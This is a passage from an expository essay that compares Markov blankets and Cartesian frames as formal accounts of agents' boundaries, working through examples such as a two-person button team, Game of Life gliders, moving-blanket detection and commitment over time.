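*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calls a process that moves at random between finitely many states strongly lumpable if any two detailed states that the coarse description merges have the same probability of moving into each coarse state. Kemeny and Snell proved that the coarse process has no memory for every starting distribution if and only if this condition holds. The 14 dark arrangements fail it because two of them lead to light and twelve do not. A coarsening that meets the condition also keeps an equilibrium system at equilibrium, where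 inferring blankets from missing links is usually sound. But *Software in the natural world* (2024) notes that most coarsenings break the memoryless property.

Friston assumes that the states he drops change much faster than the ones he keeps, so their effects fade before the remaining states change. He therefore doesn't require exact lumpability. This is a reasonable approximation for a membrane whose temperature differences vanish in a fraction of a second, but not for the coins, where the effects of what is dropped never fade. In a footnote to *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston mentions a more refined version in which the average internal state depends on how the blanket is moving as well as on its current state, but he omits it for simplicity.

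Forgetting quickly is not enough, because two particles can also receive the same noise. Alice and Bob, in their separate rooms, watch one thermometer. Suppose its reading flickers much faster than they can revise their estimates, but strongly enough to affect them. The recursion would drop the reading, which had screened Alice and Bob from each other, and add its flicker to the noise in each estimate. No link would then remain between them, and an equation with independent noise would treat them as unrelated, although the same flicker affects both.

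Friston avoids this by assuming that the particles at any one level are similar enough that the fast modes of one have almost no effect on the slow modes of another. He calls this the ensemble assumption. It may hold for nearly identical molecules, but it is a strange assumption to make about two people and a thermometer, or about the departments of a company. He also ignores correlations among the noise terms at the higher level, saying that a change of coordinates could deal with them in principle. But if the noise is correlated between two particles, any coordinates that remove the correlation would have to mix the particles, and the resulting variables would belong to neither particle.

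Friston looks for a new partition in every round, so he doesn't assume that old blankets remain blankets. But he looks for new blankets in the links that remain after the reduction, and shared noise doesn't appear as a link.

### Why frames survive so easily

A subagent relation survives every coarsening of the worlds, while a blanket survives only some coarsenings of its variables. This is partly because the definition of a Cartesian frame is so permissive. Any matrix of worlds is a frame, and replacing its entries always gives another matrix. A blanket is a claim about probabilities and can be false, so we learn something about an organism if a coarse blanket does screen its inside from its surroundings. A subagent relation would survive whatever the world was like, so we can't learn anything about the world from the fact that it survives.

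The comparison also favours frames because p changes only the worlds, whereas Friston merges the states of the parts. Frames are less robust if we merge an agent's options. Suppose Alice can press the button gently or hard, and only pressing hard makes a noise. If the worlds record the noise, we can't replace both options with a single option "press", because the matrix would need two entries in one cell. We can merge two options only if they lead to the same coarse world in every column. This is close to the lumpability condition, but with deterministic outcomes instead of probabilities.

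If the options fail this test, the only alternative left is to treat how hard Alice presses as part of the environment. The frame is then still valid, but it describes a different agent, which is only a multiplicative subagent of Alice. A board that treats "launch the product" as one option faces the same choice. It can either record so little about the outcome that every way of launching counts as the same, or treat the staff who decide how to launch as part of its environment.

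## Dividing the world's parts or dividing its possibilities

Markov blankets and Cartesian frames both start from a world already divided into pieces. For blankets the pieces are variables, such as the temperature of a patch of membrane, and for frames they are options, such as "press the button". Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, compares two more basic kinds of division. The first sorts the world's objects into those inside an agent and those outside it. The second divides the states the world could be in, and he argues that it is more general.

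### Objects and states

Garrabrant imagines a world of basic objects, such as atoms, each of which can be in one of several states. The objects form a set R. A complete description of the world gives a state for every object, and the set of all such descriptions is S. To point to an agent, we can list the objects inside it, which splits R into two groups that don't overlap:

R = a ⊔ e

Or we can list the states that the agent could be in and the states that everything else could be in, which factors S into two sets:

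S = A × E

He calls the first a boundary and the second a frame. His frames are stricter than Cartesian frames because every pair of options must produce a different world. If we coarsen the worlds so that several pairs can produce the same one, we get an ordinary Cartesian frame.

Every boundary gives a frame, since we can let A contain all the combined states of the objects in a, and E all those of the objects in e. The reverse is not true. Suppose the only objects are Alice's finger and Bob's finger, and each either presses or doesn't. The world then has four states, and there are three ways to factor them into a pair of yes-or-no questions:

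| First question | Second question |
|---|---|
| Does Alice press? | Does Bob press? |
| Does Alice press? | Do they both do the same thing? |
| Does Bob press? | Do they both do the same thing? |

In each row, either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second, and the two answers together determine the state. But only the first row follows the division into fingers. The share of factorizations that follow the division into objects shrinks quickly as objects are added. Three objects with two states each have eight joint states, which can be factored in 840 ways into a two-way question and a four-way question. Only three of the 840 separate one object from the other two.

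### Where the parts come from

A feature can matter even if it has no location. Suppose Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button, and Bob then copies her choice to send the message "yes" or does the opposite to send "no". Someone who watches only one of them learns nothing about the message, because it depends on whether their choices match.

Garrabrant's examples are genes, memes and algorithms. We can say roughly which atoms make up Canada, but a gene has copies in billions of cells, and an algorithm can run on many machines at once. He also includes an organism whose surroundings contain predictions of what it will do, since information about the organism is then also outside its body. He expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones, so a theory of agents should be able to describe them.

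He also doubts that we should trust a given list of objects. The list could be wrong, and someone who starts from it has already solved part of the problem, because picking out small objects and large ones are both ways of finding interesting features in the state space. He concedes that this second argument is weaker than it sounds, as the two steps are of different kinds. His earlier theory of finite factored sets was largely a search for the one true factorisation underneath all the others, and he now thinks it won't be that simple. The two-finger example already illustrates the difficulty, since no finer factorisation underlies all three rows of the table. Three independent yes-or-no questions need eight states, and there are only four.

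Friston's recursion is partly like frames, because the slow modes it keeps are new variables rather than a selection of the old ones. But each mode combines states from a single particle, so a feature involving both fingers can appear only after the recursion has put both fingers in one particle.

Garrabrant wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* partly in response to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world into a living system's viscera (its interior), its boundary and its environment. He notes that these need not be distinct regions of space. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, he objects to reserving the word "boundary" for divisions of physical objects. He wants it to cover social boundaries too, which he thinks can often be expressed "as Markov blankets in a more abstract space". He proposes saying "parts" when dividing objects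 and "factors" when dividing states. Garrabrant agreed completely and said he wasn't happy with any of the post's vocabulary.

Critch is right that nothing in the definition of a blanket ties it to physical objects, and free energy theorists already use this freedom. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) begins by writing the space of all states as a product of external, blanket and internal states, which is a factorisation in Garrabrant's sense. *Markov blankets in the brain* (Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues, 2020) describes a blanket between two neurons that consists of the two cells' voltages rather than the cell membrane. It separates the cells' conductances, which measure how easily ions pass through their channels. Each neuron's own voltage is its active state and the other's voltage is its sensory state, so both neurons have the same blanket. Garrabrant's argument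 therefore counts against starting from a list of objects, but not against blankets.

A commenter on the post thinks the two projects have different aims and so shouldn't be compared on generality. Garrabrant wants a language for the theory of agents as a whole, while Critch wants a necessary condition for an agent to be present. For example, Garrabrant's language should be able to describe a gas in thermal equilibrium, which Critch's condition should rule out as an agent.

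The commenter's distinction explains why being able to write down a frame for the Earth's atmosphere isn't a serious problem. A blanket alone wouldn't be a much better test of agency, since missing links are most reliable as evidence of a blanket at equilibrium. Critch's definition excludes the gas through its final clause, which requires the boundary and the viscera to jointly make decisions that maintain the system's defining properties, including the property of making such decisions.

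### Boundaries with some thickness

The boundaries so far have been what Garrabrant calls thin, meaning that everything is either inside or outside. He treats a thick boundary, such as a cell's membrane, as the overlap between the inside and the outside.

To see what this does to the states, take a row of three squares that can each be black or white, and let the middle square be the boundary. The inside consists of the left and middle squares, so it has four states. The outside consists of the middle and right squares, so it also has four. Free pairing would give 16 combinations, but only eight are possible, because both sides have to agree about the middle square. Once we know its colour, the left and right squares can combine freely, which gives 2 × 2 states if it is black and 2 × 2 if it is white. Garrabrant writes the general pattern, which he calls a thick frame, as

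S = Σ (A|b) × (E|b).

The sum runs over the boundary's possible states b, and A|b and E|b are the inside and outside states that agree with b. It has the same form as the formula for a Markov blanket, in which the joint probability of inside and outside, given the blanket, is a product. Garrabrant also says that the boundary "screens off" the inside from the outside. But by "independent" he means that the two sides can occur in any combination, and he doesn't specify how often each combination occurs.

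With finitely many states, a perfect blanket always gives a thick frame. Given b, the probability of an inside state occurring with an outside state is the product of their separate probabilities, so every inside state that is possible for that b can occur with every outside state that is. The converse fails. Suppose the left and right squares have the same colour 99% of the time, whatever the colour of the middle one. All eight states are possible, so the middle square gives a thick frame, but it is a very poor blanket.

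Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, connect the two kinds of independence. They start with a factored set of states and consider every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. A variable's history is the set of factors it depends on, given whatever we hold constant. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. The main theorem is that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in all of those distributions.

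The history can grow when we learn something. In the paper's example, two coins are independent until someone reveals that they show the same side, after which we can infer either result from the other. In a two-by-two table of results, "the same side" fills two opposite corners. The coins would stay independent only if the remaining cells formed a rectangle, so that every remaining result for one coin could occur with every remaining result for the other. In the same kind of table for Alice's and Bob's choices, "the button is down" leaves three of the four cells, which isn't a rectangle either. So the button can't screen Alice's press from Bob's, whatever the probabilities, as long as each of them might or might not press.

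*Factored space models* is also useful for describing a whole together with its parts. A gas's temperature is a function of its particles' energies, just as "somebody presses" is a function of what Alice and Bob do. The paper shows that when a network contains both levels, its arrows generally cannot be drawn to match the probabilities exactly. In a factored space, the team's choice is a variable with a history, like any other.

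### What each formalism needs

Looking for a blanket requires a list of variables, a joint probability distribution over them, and a choice of which variables are internal. The distribution can come from data or from a model of the dynamics. For Gaussian distributions, *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* shows a simple way to test a proposed blanket, which is to invert the covariance matrix and check that every entry of the inverse linking an internal variable to an external one is zero.

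A frame needs possible worlds instead of probabilities, and every option of the agent must be able to occur with every option of the environment. This is hard to check because we observe only one combination at a time. If Alice pressed the button today and Bob didn't, we have seen one cell of the matrix. The other three describe what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, and we need a theory of how the button works to fill them in.

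### A translation through policies

One can nevertheless turn many blankets into frames. The construction below combines Friston's definitions with Garrabrant's, though neither gives it in this form. Critch comes close when he describes his scheme as a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided into boundary and viscera. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* also comes close, since it assumes a boundary between agent and environment and distinguishes actions, observations, internal states and environmental states.

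Suppose that at each time step a system receives a sensation s and then takes an action a. Suppose also, as Hipólito and colleagues require, that changes in the internal and active states don't depend directly on external states, and that changes in the external and sensory states don't depend directly on internal ones.

An option for the agent is a policy π, which gives an action for every possible history of sensations. An option for the environment is a response rule ρ, which gives the next sensation for every possible history of actions. Together, they produce a single run of events:

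s₁ = ρ(no actions yet), a₁ = π(s₁), s₂ = ρ(a₁), a₂ = π(s₁, s₂), and so on.

If we treat runs as worlds, this is a Cartesian frame. The frame is large even for very simple systems. With two rounds, two possible sensations and two possible actions, the matrix has 64 policies as rows and eight response rules as columns, but only 16 different runs as entries.

A Markov blanket also appears inside a Cartesian frame. A run fits a policy if the policy gives the run's actions in response to its sensations, and it fits a response rule if the rule gives the run's sensations in response to its actions. Combining any policy and any rule that fit the run produces that same run, because the policy and rule generate each step from the ones before it. The cells that contain a given run therefore form a rectangle. If the policy and response rule are chosen at random and independently, then once the run is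 known, learning the rule gives no further information about the policy. The full record of sensations and actions is therefore a Markov blanket between the policy and the rule, and because it covers the whole past, it allows for memory. Garrabrant similarly suggests that we might count the history of an agent's development as part of its boundary.

Teams work the same way. Let X contain Alice's policies, Y Bob's policies, and Z the response rules of the world beyond the team. Some of Alice's sensations come from Bob, for example when he glances at her. The team has the options X × Y and faces Z. If we externalise Bob's policies, we get Alice's frame, which has the options X and faces Y × Z. Alice's frame is therefore, by definition, a multiplicative subagent of the team's. The same is true of each member's frame whenever members with blankets of this kind form a team that has such a blanket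 of its own.

The rows are less clearly options. A cell's chemistry might give it only one policy, and so only one row. We can get more rows by varying the cell's internal starting state and the random events inside it, since each combination determines a policy. But the same method gives a pendulum clock a row for every position it could start from. So we can construct a matrix for anything with a suitable blanket, but the matrix doesn't show whether anything is making a choice.

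### Where the translation fails

The construction fails if the two sides respond to each other at the same instant. Suppose Alice presses exactly when Bob is not pressing, and Bob presses exactly when Alice is not. Two outcomes fit this description, so one cell of the matrix would need two entries. A short delay between action and response solves the problem.

If chance doesn't select the policy and the response rule independently, we can still write down the matrix, but the record of sensations and actions no longer screens the inside from the outside. Independence fails, for example, when one source of noise reaches both sides or when two members are copies of one program.

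Real boundaries also leak. Critch measures this with what he calls infiltration, which is the conditional mutual information

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

where V is the viscera, A and P are the active and passive parts of the boundary, and E is the environment. It shows how much the environment's present state adds to our predictions about the system's next step once we know the system's present state. Exfiltration is the same quantity with the two sides swapped. Garrabrant describes the two directions in more human terms. If the outside can't control the inside, the agent keeps its free will, and if information can't get out, it keeps its privacy.

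Critch's measures suit the translation better than a blanket made of momentary states. When Alice and Bob watch the same thermometer from separate rooms, their estimates have about 0.03 bits of mutual information given the current reading. Infiltration and exfiltration are still zero, because each person's next estimate depends only on their current one, the reading and fresh noise. But neither measure would detect noise that affects both sides in the same step, so a system can pass Critch's test and still violate the assumption about chance.

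Even a successful translation loses the probabilities. If Alice and Bob each pressed the button only 1% of the time, their presses would share about 0.02 bits of information given the button's state, instead of 0.19, but their matrices would stay the same. The free energy principle can't be stated for a frame, because surprise can't be defined without probabilities.

The matrix also doesn't show whether the agent is in one place or spread over a continent, because a policy records only which actions follow which sensations. A brain that works out its response and a lookup table that stores the same response therefore have identical rows, and the clean-up deletes one of them. Garrabrant would count the loss of location as an advantage, since he wants to describe algorithms and memes, but a biologist trying to find the edge of a cell needs to know where things are.

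To go back from a frame to a blanket, we have to add probabilities. We can assign independent probabilities to the agent's options and the environment's options, then check whether the two remain independent given the resulting world. They do if the cells that contain each world form a rectangle. Alice's frame meets this condition when the worlds record who pressed, because each world then fills a single cell. It fails when they record only the button's state, because "down" fills three cells in an L shape.

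### Bob's place in the button team

The two formalisms put Bob in different places even in the simplest version of the button team, where he and Alice each toss a fair coin to decide whether to press.

The button goes down three times out of four. When it does, three equally likely combinations remain, and our uncertainty about whether Alice pressed is about 0.92 bits. Finding out what Bob did reduces this by about 0.25 bits, to an average of 0.67, because one bit remains if he pressed, which has a chance of two in three, and none remains if he didn't. When the button stays up, we already know that neither of them pressed, so the reduction is zero. On average, then, the two presses share ¾ × 0.25, or about 0.19 bits, once we know the button's state.

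So Alice's blanket includes Bob, as the button's other parent, while her frame puts him in the environment.

The disagreement sharpens when we divide Alice's blanket into sensory and active states. Hipólito and colleagues count the children of the internal states as active, together with the children's other parents. This makes Bob one of Alice's active states, even though active states are supposed to carry influence from the inside to the outside and nothing Alice does affects Bob's coin. They warn that the labels are only names for statistical constructs, so Bob can be called active without carrying any influence from Alice.

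Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* defines a "thing" as a set of internal states together with their blanket, so Alice would include Bob and the button. Friston's grouping rule starts with the most densely connected state, which is the button rather than Alice. With one internal state per particle, the rule produces a single particle with the button inside and Alice, Bob and the lamp on its surface. This shows that the rule groups states by how they are connected, regardless of who makes the decisions. It doesn't refute the rule, which Friston did not design for a network of four nodes.

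Much of the conflict disappears if we separate Alice's decision from her finger. The decision moves the finger, and the finger moves the button. The blanket of her decision is then only her finger, and Bob is outside it, just as he is in her frame. The same kind of change moved the doctor's hammer off the patient's blanket. But if we count her finger as part of Alice, Bob is back in the blanket. Her frame is the same in both cases, as long as her finger always moves as she decides.

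Both placements of Bob are useful. If the manager finds the button down and wants to know whether Alice pressed it, she should ask what Bob did, because Alice's blanket includes him. If Alice wants to know what she can bring about, she has to treat Bob's choice as something she can't set, as her frame does. The two accounts don't conflict about the pair as a whole. The button separates Alice and Bob from the lamp, and their joint frame gives them control of the button.

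### Fewer options, same blanket

The translation covers only multiplicative subagents. Nested blankets have no counterpart to an additive subagent, such as the driver who has committed to avoiding the country road. Nesting relates the variables of a part to those of a larger whole. Her commitment removes one of the values a variable can take but leaves the set of variables unchanged, so she has the same candidate blankets as before.

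If we describe her commitment by setting the probability of the country road to zero, we get two distributions over the same variables, with no blanket nested inside another. In a team, such a change can also make members' actions dependent when they were independent before. Suppose Alice and Bob commit to having exactly one of them press the button, and toss a fair coin to decide who. In frames that record who pressed, the committed team is an additive subagent of the original team. But the mutual information between their presses is now one bit, and it remains one bit when we condition on the button being down.

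Probabilities also can't distinguish a commitment from a habit. A driver who has given up the country road and one who could take it but never does will produce the same record of journeys. In a Cartesian frame, only the second driver still has the third row, which represents taking the country road.

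## Agents that move, replace their members or bind themselves

A driver who commits to a route changes what she can do, but the same variables still describe her. Organisms, by contrast, keep behaving in much the same way while their material is replaced. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its whole outer membrane in roughly four to ten minutes, and this turnover lets it crawl. If the variables in its blanket describe particular molecules, they will soon describe molecules that have moved elsewhere.

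Kathryn Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, concludes that organisms do not have stable Markov blankets. Friston denied that a candle flame has a blanket because its particles never stay put, and Nave replies that cells are much more like flames than like pendulums. The variables could instead describe functional parts, such as "the membrane at the leading edge", whichever molecules make it up at the time, but Nave argues that we would then have to recognise the organism's organisation through the turnover before we could test for independence, which leaves it unclear what the blanket adds. Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, agrees that the blankets of biological agents are neither unique nor stationary, but he thinks this supports the view that minds can extend beyond the brain.

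### A glider with two possible paths

Movement is a problem even for things with no material to replace. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that passes through four phases and then returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal, although the cells of the grid never move.

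Suppose a second glider may be approaching. Some collisions leave a single glider heading back the way one of the two came, so the first glider will either carry on or turn round.

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that no blanket can follow something like the glider, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. The network has one node for each cell at each step. If the glider's path is certain, the nodes it will pass through form a slanted tube, and we can draw a blanket around the tube. If the path may fork, we have to choose which nodes to include. If we include both branches, we take in empty grid, because the glider will use only one of them. If we include only the nodes that the glider is certain to occupy, we lose it at the fork. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* has the same argument with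 a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions.

A blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, so finding out which way the glider went doesn't help. If we fixed the state of every cell, any two sets of cells would be trivially independent.

Cells in the Game of Life affect only their neighbours, so it is easy to find a blanket around any patch of grid. Demski objects that the patch is not the glider, which moves across the grid. This objection is separate from the problem of leaks. He considers giving the agent a single node that represents it wherever it is, but someone who can build that network has already found the agent.

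### Blankets made of any variable

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski was defining blankets too narrowly. He said a blanket can be any variable that makes one group of variables independent of another, including a complicated function of the entire physical state, and not just a set of nodes in a causal network. Demski later gave the temperature of someone's skin and the light falling on it as examples. Both are well defined at every moment, even though the skin keeps moving.

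Wentworth's reply works for the glider. Suppose it is equally likely to be in patch A or patch B of an otherwise empty grid, and equally likely to be in any of its four phases. The cells in A and the cells in B share one bit of information, because if A is empty the glider must be in B. Once we know the glider's position, they share no information. The glider's phase is a variable of Wentworth's kind because we work it out from both patches and it means the same thing wherever the glider is.

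Demski accepted the reply. He added a note saying he had wrongly assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model, and he qualified the title with "Unless they're non-causal".

Wentworth still thinks that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but he then argued that the simplest account leaves out something about where the agent is. In the two-patch example, it leaves out the glider's position, which we have to know before the patches become independent. He suspected that anyone who knows which function of the variables is the blanket must already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since we can know that skin temperature and lighting belong to a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski is right, but someone still has to write down a rule for recognising skin or gliders, because the definition of a blanket doesn't supply one.

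Eisenstat was also only partly satisfied. In a causal network, arrows show which parts of a boundary carry influence in and which carry it out. An arbitrary function of the world's state has no arrows, so we may lose the distinction between an agent's inputs and its outputs. Someone in the discussion proposed a causal model of the larger variables in which every intervention corresponds to an intervention on the smaller ones, but nobody there worked this out for a moving agent.

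The exchange affects Andrew Critch's definition less than Demski expected. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary as a function of the state of the whole world, so the boundary can depend on where the organism is. But Critch's measures of leakage require a probability distribution over the world's possible histories, and the results depend on which distribution we choose. If the grid never contains anything except one glider, many ways of dividing it will leak very little because so little happens. We need histories in which other patterns come near the glider to learn whether it holds together.

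### Learning a moving blanket from data

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find moving blankets automatically. Their algorithm takes repeated measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse, and labels each element as inside, boundary or environment at every time step. The labels can change, so a boundary can travel through a medium or exchange material with it.

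The algorithm also summarises each of the three groups by a few large-scale variables, z for the inside, b for the boundary and s for the environment. In the version that Beck and Ramstead tested, these change from one step to the next as follows, leaving out constant terms:

s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

The equation for the environment (s) does not include the inside (z), or vice versa, so the two can affect each other only through the boundary. Similarly, an element's label cannot change from environment to inside, or back, without the element spending time in the boundary.

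These rules allow a huge number of blankets, because every element has a blanket at every moment. Beck and Ramstead therefore look for the labels that make the whole system's behaviour simplest to describe. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and the large-scale variables, then updates the equations and repeats. They ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards fitting the data and penalises unnecessary complexity.

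They tested it on four simulated systems. One was a Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass a swing from one end to the other. Friston's earlier method, with fixed blankets, finds a single object centred on the middle ball however the balls move. The new algorithm most often labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object and the resting balls as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly, at collisions. In the next most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary between a swinging ball on the left and one on the right.

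Beck and Ramstead used 200 simulated burns of the fuse, measured at 200 places and 800 points in time. The labels followed the flame along the fuse, with a boundary at its front and another at its back, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. So a flame can have a blanket if the blanket is allowed to move. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but they scored worse. Oddly, the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the internal variable tracked the heat released.

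The third system was a Lorenz attractor, a single point that circles chaotically around two regions. The algorithm labeled the point "object" near one region, "environment" near the other and "boundary" between them. The fourth was a soup of particles that forms something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects but used only five: the initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a membrane with rotating arms, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

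These results counter the claim that blankets must stay attached to the same matter. But the equations impose the separation between inside and outside instead of testing for it, so the results don't show that the blankets are free of leaks. Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction. It treats every nonlinear effect as noise, and without new data the labels soon become uninformative.

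The method also cannot yet represent agents made of agents. It can identify several objects, each with its own boundary, in one shared environment, but it cannot place one object inside another. It therefore labels the simulated cell's nucleus and membrane as neighbours and has no label for the cell that contains both.

Beck also commented on Demski's post, arguing that blankets can move and that the intersection of any two blankets is a blanket. Another commenter refuted the second claim with a three-by-three network whose arrows run right and down. The blankets of the top two corners overlap only in the node between them, which cannot screen off either corner from the node directly below that corner. The claim reappears in a caption in the 2025 paper, but the paper's algorithm doesn't depend on it.

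### Giving up control to gain observation

A Cartesian frame has no locations, so a moving agent needs no special treatment. The policy "turn back if hit" can be a single row of the frame's matrix, wherever it takes the agent. But Demski says in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries»* that frames don't solve his problem either. This is plausibly because he wants to define trying not to violate another agent's boundary, and someone with only that agent's matrix can't tell which parts of the world to leave alone.

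Time is harder to represent in frames than movement is. A row can cover an agent's entire life, so "press the button every day for five years" counts as one option. Garrabrant told Critch in a comment on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that he dislikes models in which a thing simply persists along a line of time. In his own theory, a moment is a way of sorting possible histories, grouping those that agree on everything up to that moment. To get the agent's frame from that moment on, he externalises what has already happened, which makes the agent's earlier choices part of the environment.

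In his example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit number using only 0 and 1. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. At the start Yosef has eight options. He can begin with 0 or 1, and either way he has four ways to choose the third digit: always 0, always 1, the same as Zoe's digit or the opposite. Zoe has four options, because she can always write 0, always write 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it.

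Yosef does not yet observe the second digit in Garrabrant's sense. To observe it, he would need an option that begins with 0 if Zoe writes 0 and with 1 if she writes 1, but he has to begin before she does.

Externalising the first digit makes it part of the environment, which then determines the first two digits as 00, 01, 10 or 11. An option for Yosef is now a rule that gives a third digit for each of these. There are 2⁴ = 16 such rules, and they include every way of responding to Zoe, so he now observes the second digit. One rule is "copy the second digit if the first is 0, and write 1 if the first is 1". At the start, Yosef chose the first digit himself, so only half of this rule would have applied, and rules that differed only in the unused half were duplicates. These rules are now distinct because he no longer chooses the first digit.

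| Yosef's frame | Before the first digit | After the first digit | After the third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| Controls the first digit | yes | no | no |
| Controls the third digit | yes | yes | no |
| Observes the second digit | no | yes | yes |

After the third digit, he controls nothing and observes everything. Zoe's turn has no column because it doesn't change his frame. The 16 rules already cover whatever she may write.

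Garrabrant proves that control can only shrink along such a sequence and observation can only grow. Each later frame is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones, and an agent can ensure whatever its subagents can, so the later Yosef can't ensure anything that the earlier one couldn't. The later Yosef can still observe whatever the earlier one could, because each of his options picks one earlier option for each way the past may have gone. If the earlier Yosef could combine any two options according to some property, the later one can combine his own options in the same way, separately for each possible past.

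We could also represent the passage of time by commitment. If Yosef begins with 0 and we delete the rows that begin with 1, he has four options left, and he observes the second digit, as he does after externalising. But every world in his frame now begins with 0, whereas externalising keeps the worlds that begin with 1, and his options still include what he would have done in them. Garrabrant prefers to keep those worlds.

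### A new member, a departure and a promise

Suppose Carol replaces Bob on the button team and has the same two options. If the worlds record only whether the button is pressed, the team's frame and Alice's frame stay the same even if Carol hardly ever presses it, because a change in habits affects only the probabilities.

Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if swapping one's inside for the other's would not change how the boundary behaves over time. By this criterion, replacing Bob with Carol makes no difference if her visible behaviour has the same statistics as his, whatever she is thinking. The criterion depends on the surroundings, so she might be equivalent to him on this team but not on another. It also leaves out abilities she never uses, such as being able to cut the wire to the lamp, though that ability would add a row to her frame.

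Adding more detail to the worlds can distinguish even a perfect replacement from the original member. If the worlds include who pressed, "Bob only" becomes "Carol only", and the old and new frames are no longer equivalent.

In one kind of departure, Bob leaves the team but keeps his finger on the button. The team is then just Alice, with Bob in her environment, so it can no longer ensure that the button stays up. Its blanket gets bigger because it now has to include Bob as well as the button.

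Suppose instead that Bob goes home and only Alice can reach the button. If the worlds record only whether the button is down, her frame is equivalent to the old team's. If they record who pressed it, the team can still produce "Alice only" and "nobody", but no longer "both" or "Bob only". The new team is then an additive subagent of the old one, exactly as if Bob had stayed and the team had promised that he would never press. In the Markov blanket account, Bob's press is now constant, so the button is enough to screen Alice from the lamp.

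Only Beck and Ramstead's labels describe leaving as an event that happens to one continuing object. An element that was inside becomes part of the boundary and then part of the environment, while the object keeps its label. A frame has no such element to follow, so we can only write one frame for before and another for after, and compare them.

Of these three changes, Cartesian frames represent commitment best. Suppose the team promises that Alice and Bob will never both press. If the worlds record who pressed, the promise deletes the row in which both do. A Markov blanket reflects the promise only if the promise changes what Alice and Bob do. In that case, Beck and Ramstead's algorithm might treat the committed team as a new object, as it did the simulated membrane after the membrane grew rotating arms.

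### What counts as the same agent later

Frames do not track whether an agent is the same one over time. Yosef's later frame is a subagent of his earlier one, but so is the frame of any teammate. Suppose he writes the first digit and then hands over to a colleague, who sees the first two digits and writes the third. The colleague has the same 16 options and faces the same four possibilities as the later Yosef, so their frames are identical, and we need other information to tell whether Yosef stayed or left.

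With fixed blankets, an agent persists as long as its variables do, which is wrong for a slime mould described by its molecules. Moving labels are better, but they follow a pattern of behaviour more than an individual. In the Newton's cradle, the balls swinging on the left and right count as the same "object", although neither ball crosses over. In the simulated cell, the membrane counts as a different object when its shape changes.

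Martin Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, thinks identifying things one moment at a time causes trouble because we then have to match the things at one step with those at the next. The match is ambiguous when two gliders collide and one comes out. He finds the same problem with the Markov blanket in Friston's *Life as we know it*. He instead treats an entity as a whole pattern in space and time, so its past and future are part of it from the start.

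Biehl's test for such a pattern is whether every part makes the other parts more probable. He cuts the pattern into parts, divides the probability of the whole by the product of the parts' probabilities, and takes the logarithm. The result must be positive for every possible cut. The earlier glider, for example, is equally likely to be in either of two patches and in any of four phases, so its present state has a probability of 1/8, and so does the state that follows from it. The two states also occur together with a probability of 1/8, so cutting between them gives log₂(8) = 3 bits, and they belong together.

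But the empty patch also gets a positive score. The probability that B is empty is one half overall but rises to one if the glider is in A, so cutting between the glider and the empty patch gives 1 bit. Biehl's test therefore gives no reason at that cut to leave the empty patch out of the glider. The test also doesn't clearly settle the collision. The returning glider appears only if both of the others arrive, so its appearance makes each of them more probable, and all three may count as a single entity. Biehl accepts that some entities, such as soap bubbles, are not agents. He worked through only very small systems, because the calculation isn't feasible for large ones without considerable approximation.

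If an entity is a complete pattern, everything it ever does is already part of it, and it seems to have no choices left. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, address this by comparing the entity with entities in other possible histories. An entity acts at a given moment if another entity could have occupied the same cells in the same surroundings and been different one step later. This is close to comparing two rows of a Cartesian frame in one column. The difference can be in the contents of the cells or in which cells the entity occupies, so moving counts as an action. A random jump would also count, and Biehl and Polani leave such cases to be excluded by the definition of an entity or by a future account of goals.

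## Whether the whole has aims and beliefs of its own

Biehl and Polani leave goals to a future account of agents, and we cannot infer an agent's goals from its boundary alone. Suppose Alice presses the button every day because she likes the click, and Bob presses it because he thinks it rings a bell in the kitchen. The lamp in the next room lights every day, so the pair seems to want light, although neither knows the lamp exists. Neither the pair's blanket nor its joint frame depends on what Alice and Bob want.

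### Options without preferences

Garrabrant deliberately left preferences out of Cartesian frames. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post of his series, he explains that frames describe what an agent could do, not utilities or game-theoretic rationality. He leaves what the agent does and what it should do for a later layer.

We can easily add preferences for the two sides of a frame. A utility function gives each world a number for how much someone likes it. If Alice wants the button down and Bob wants it up, we can replace every "down" in Alice's matrix with (1, 0) and every "up" with (0, 1), and the result is an ordinary game between them. But the team's frame has its own rows, and Alice's and Bob's utility functions don't determine which of those rows the team prefers, so someone has to choose a third utility function for the team.

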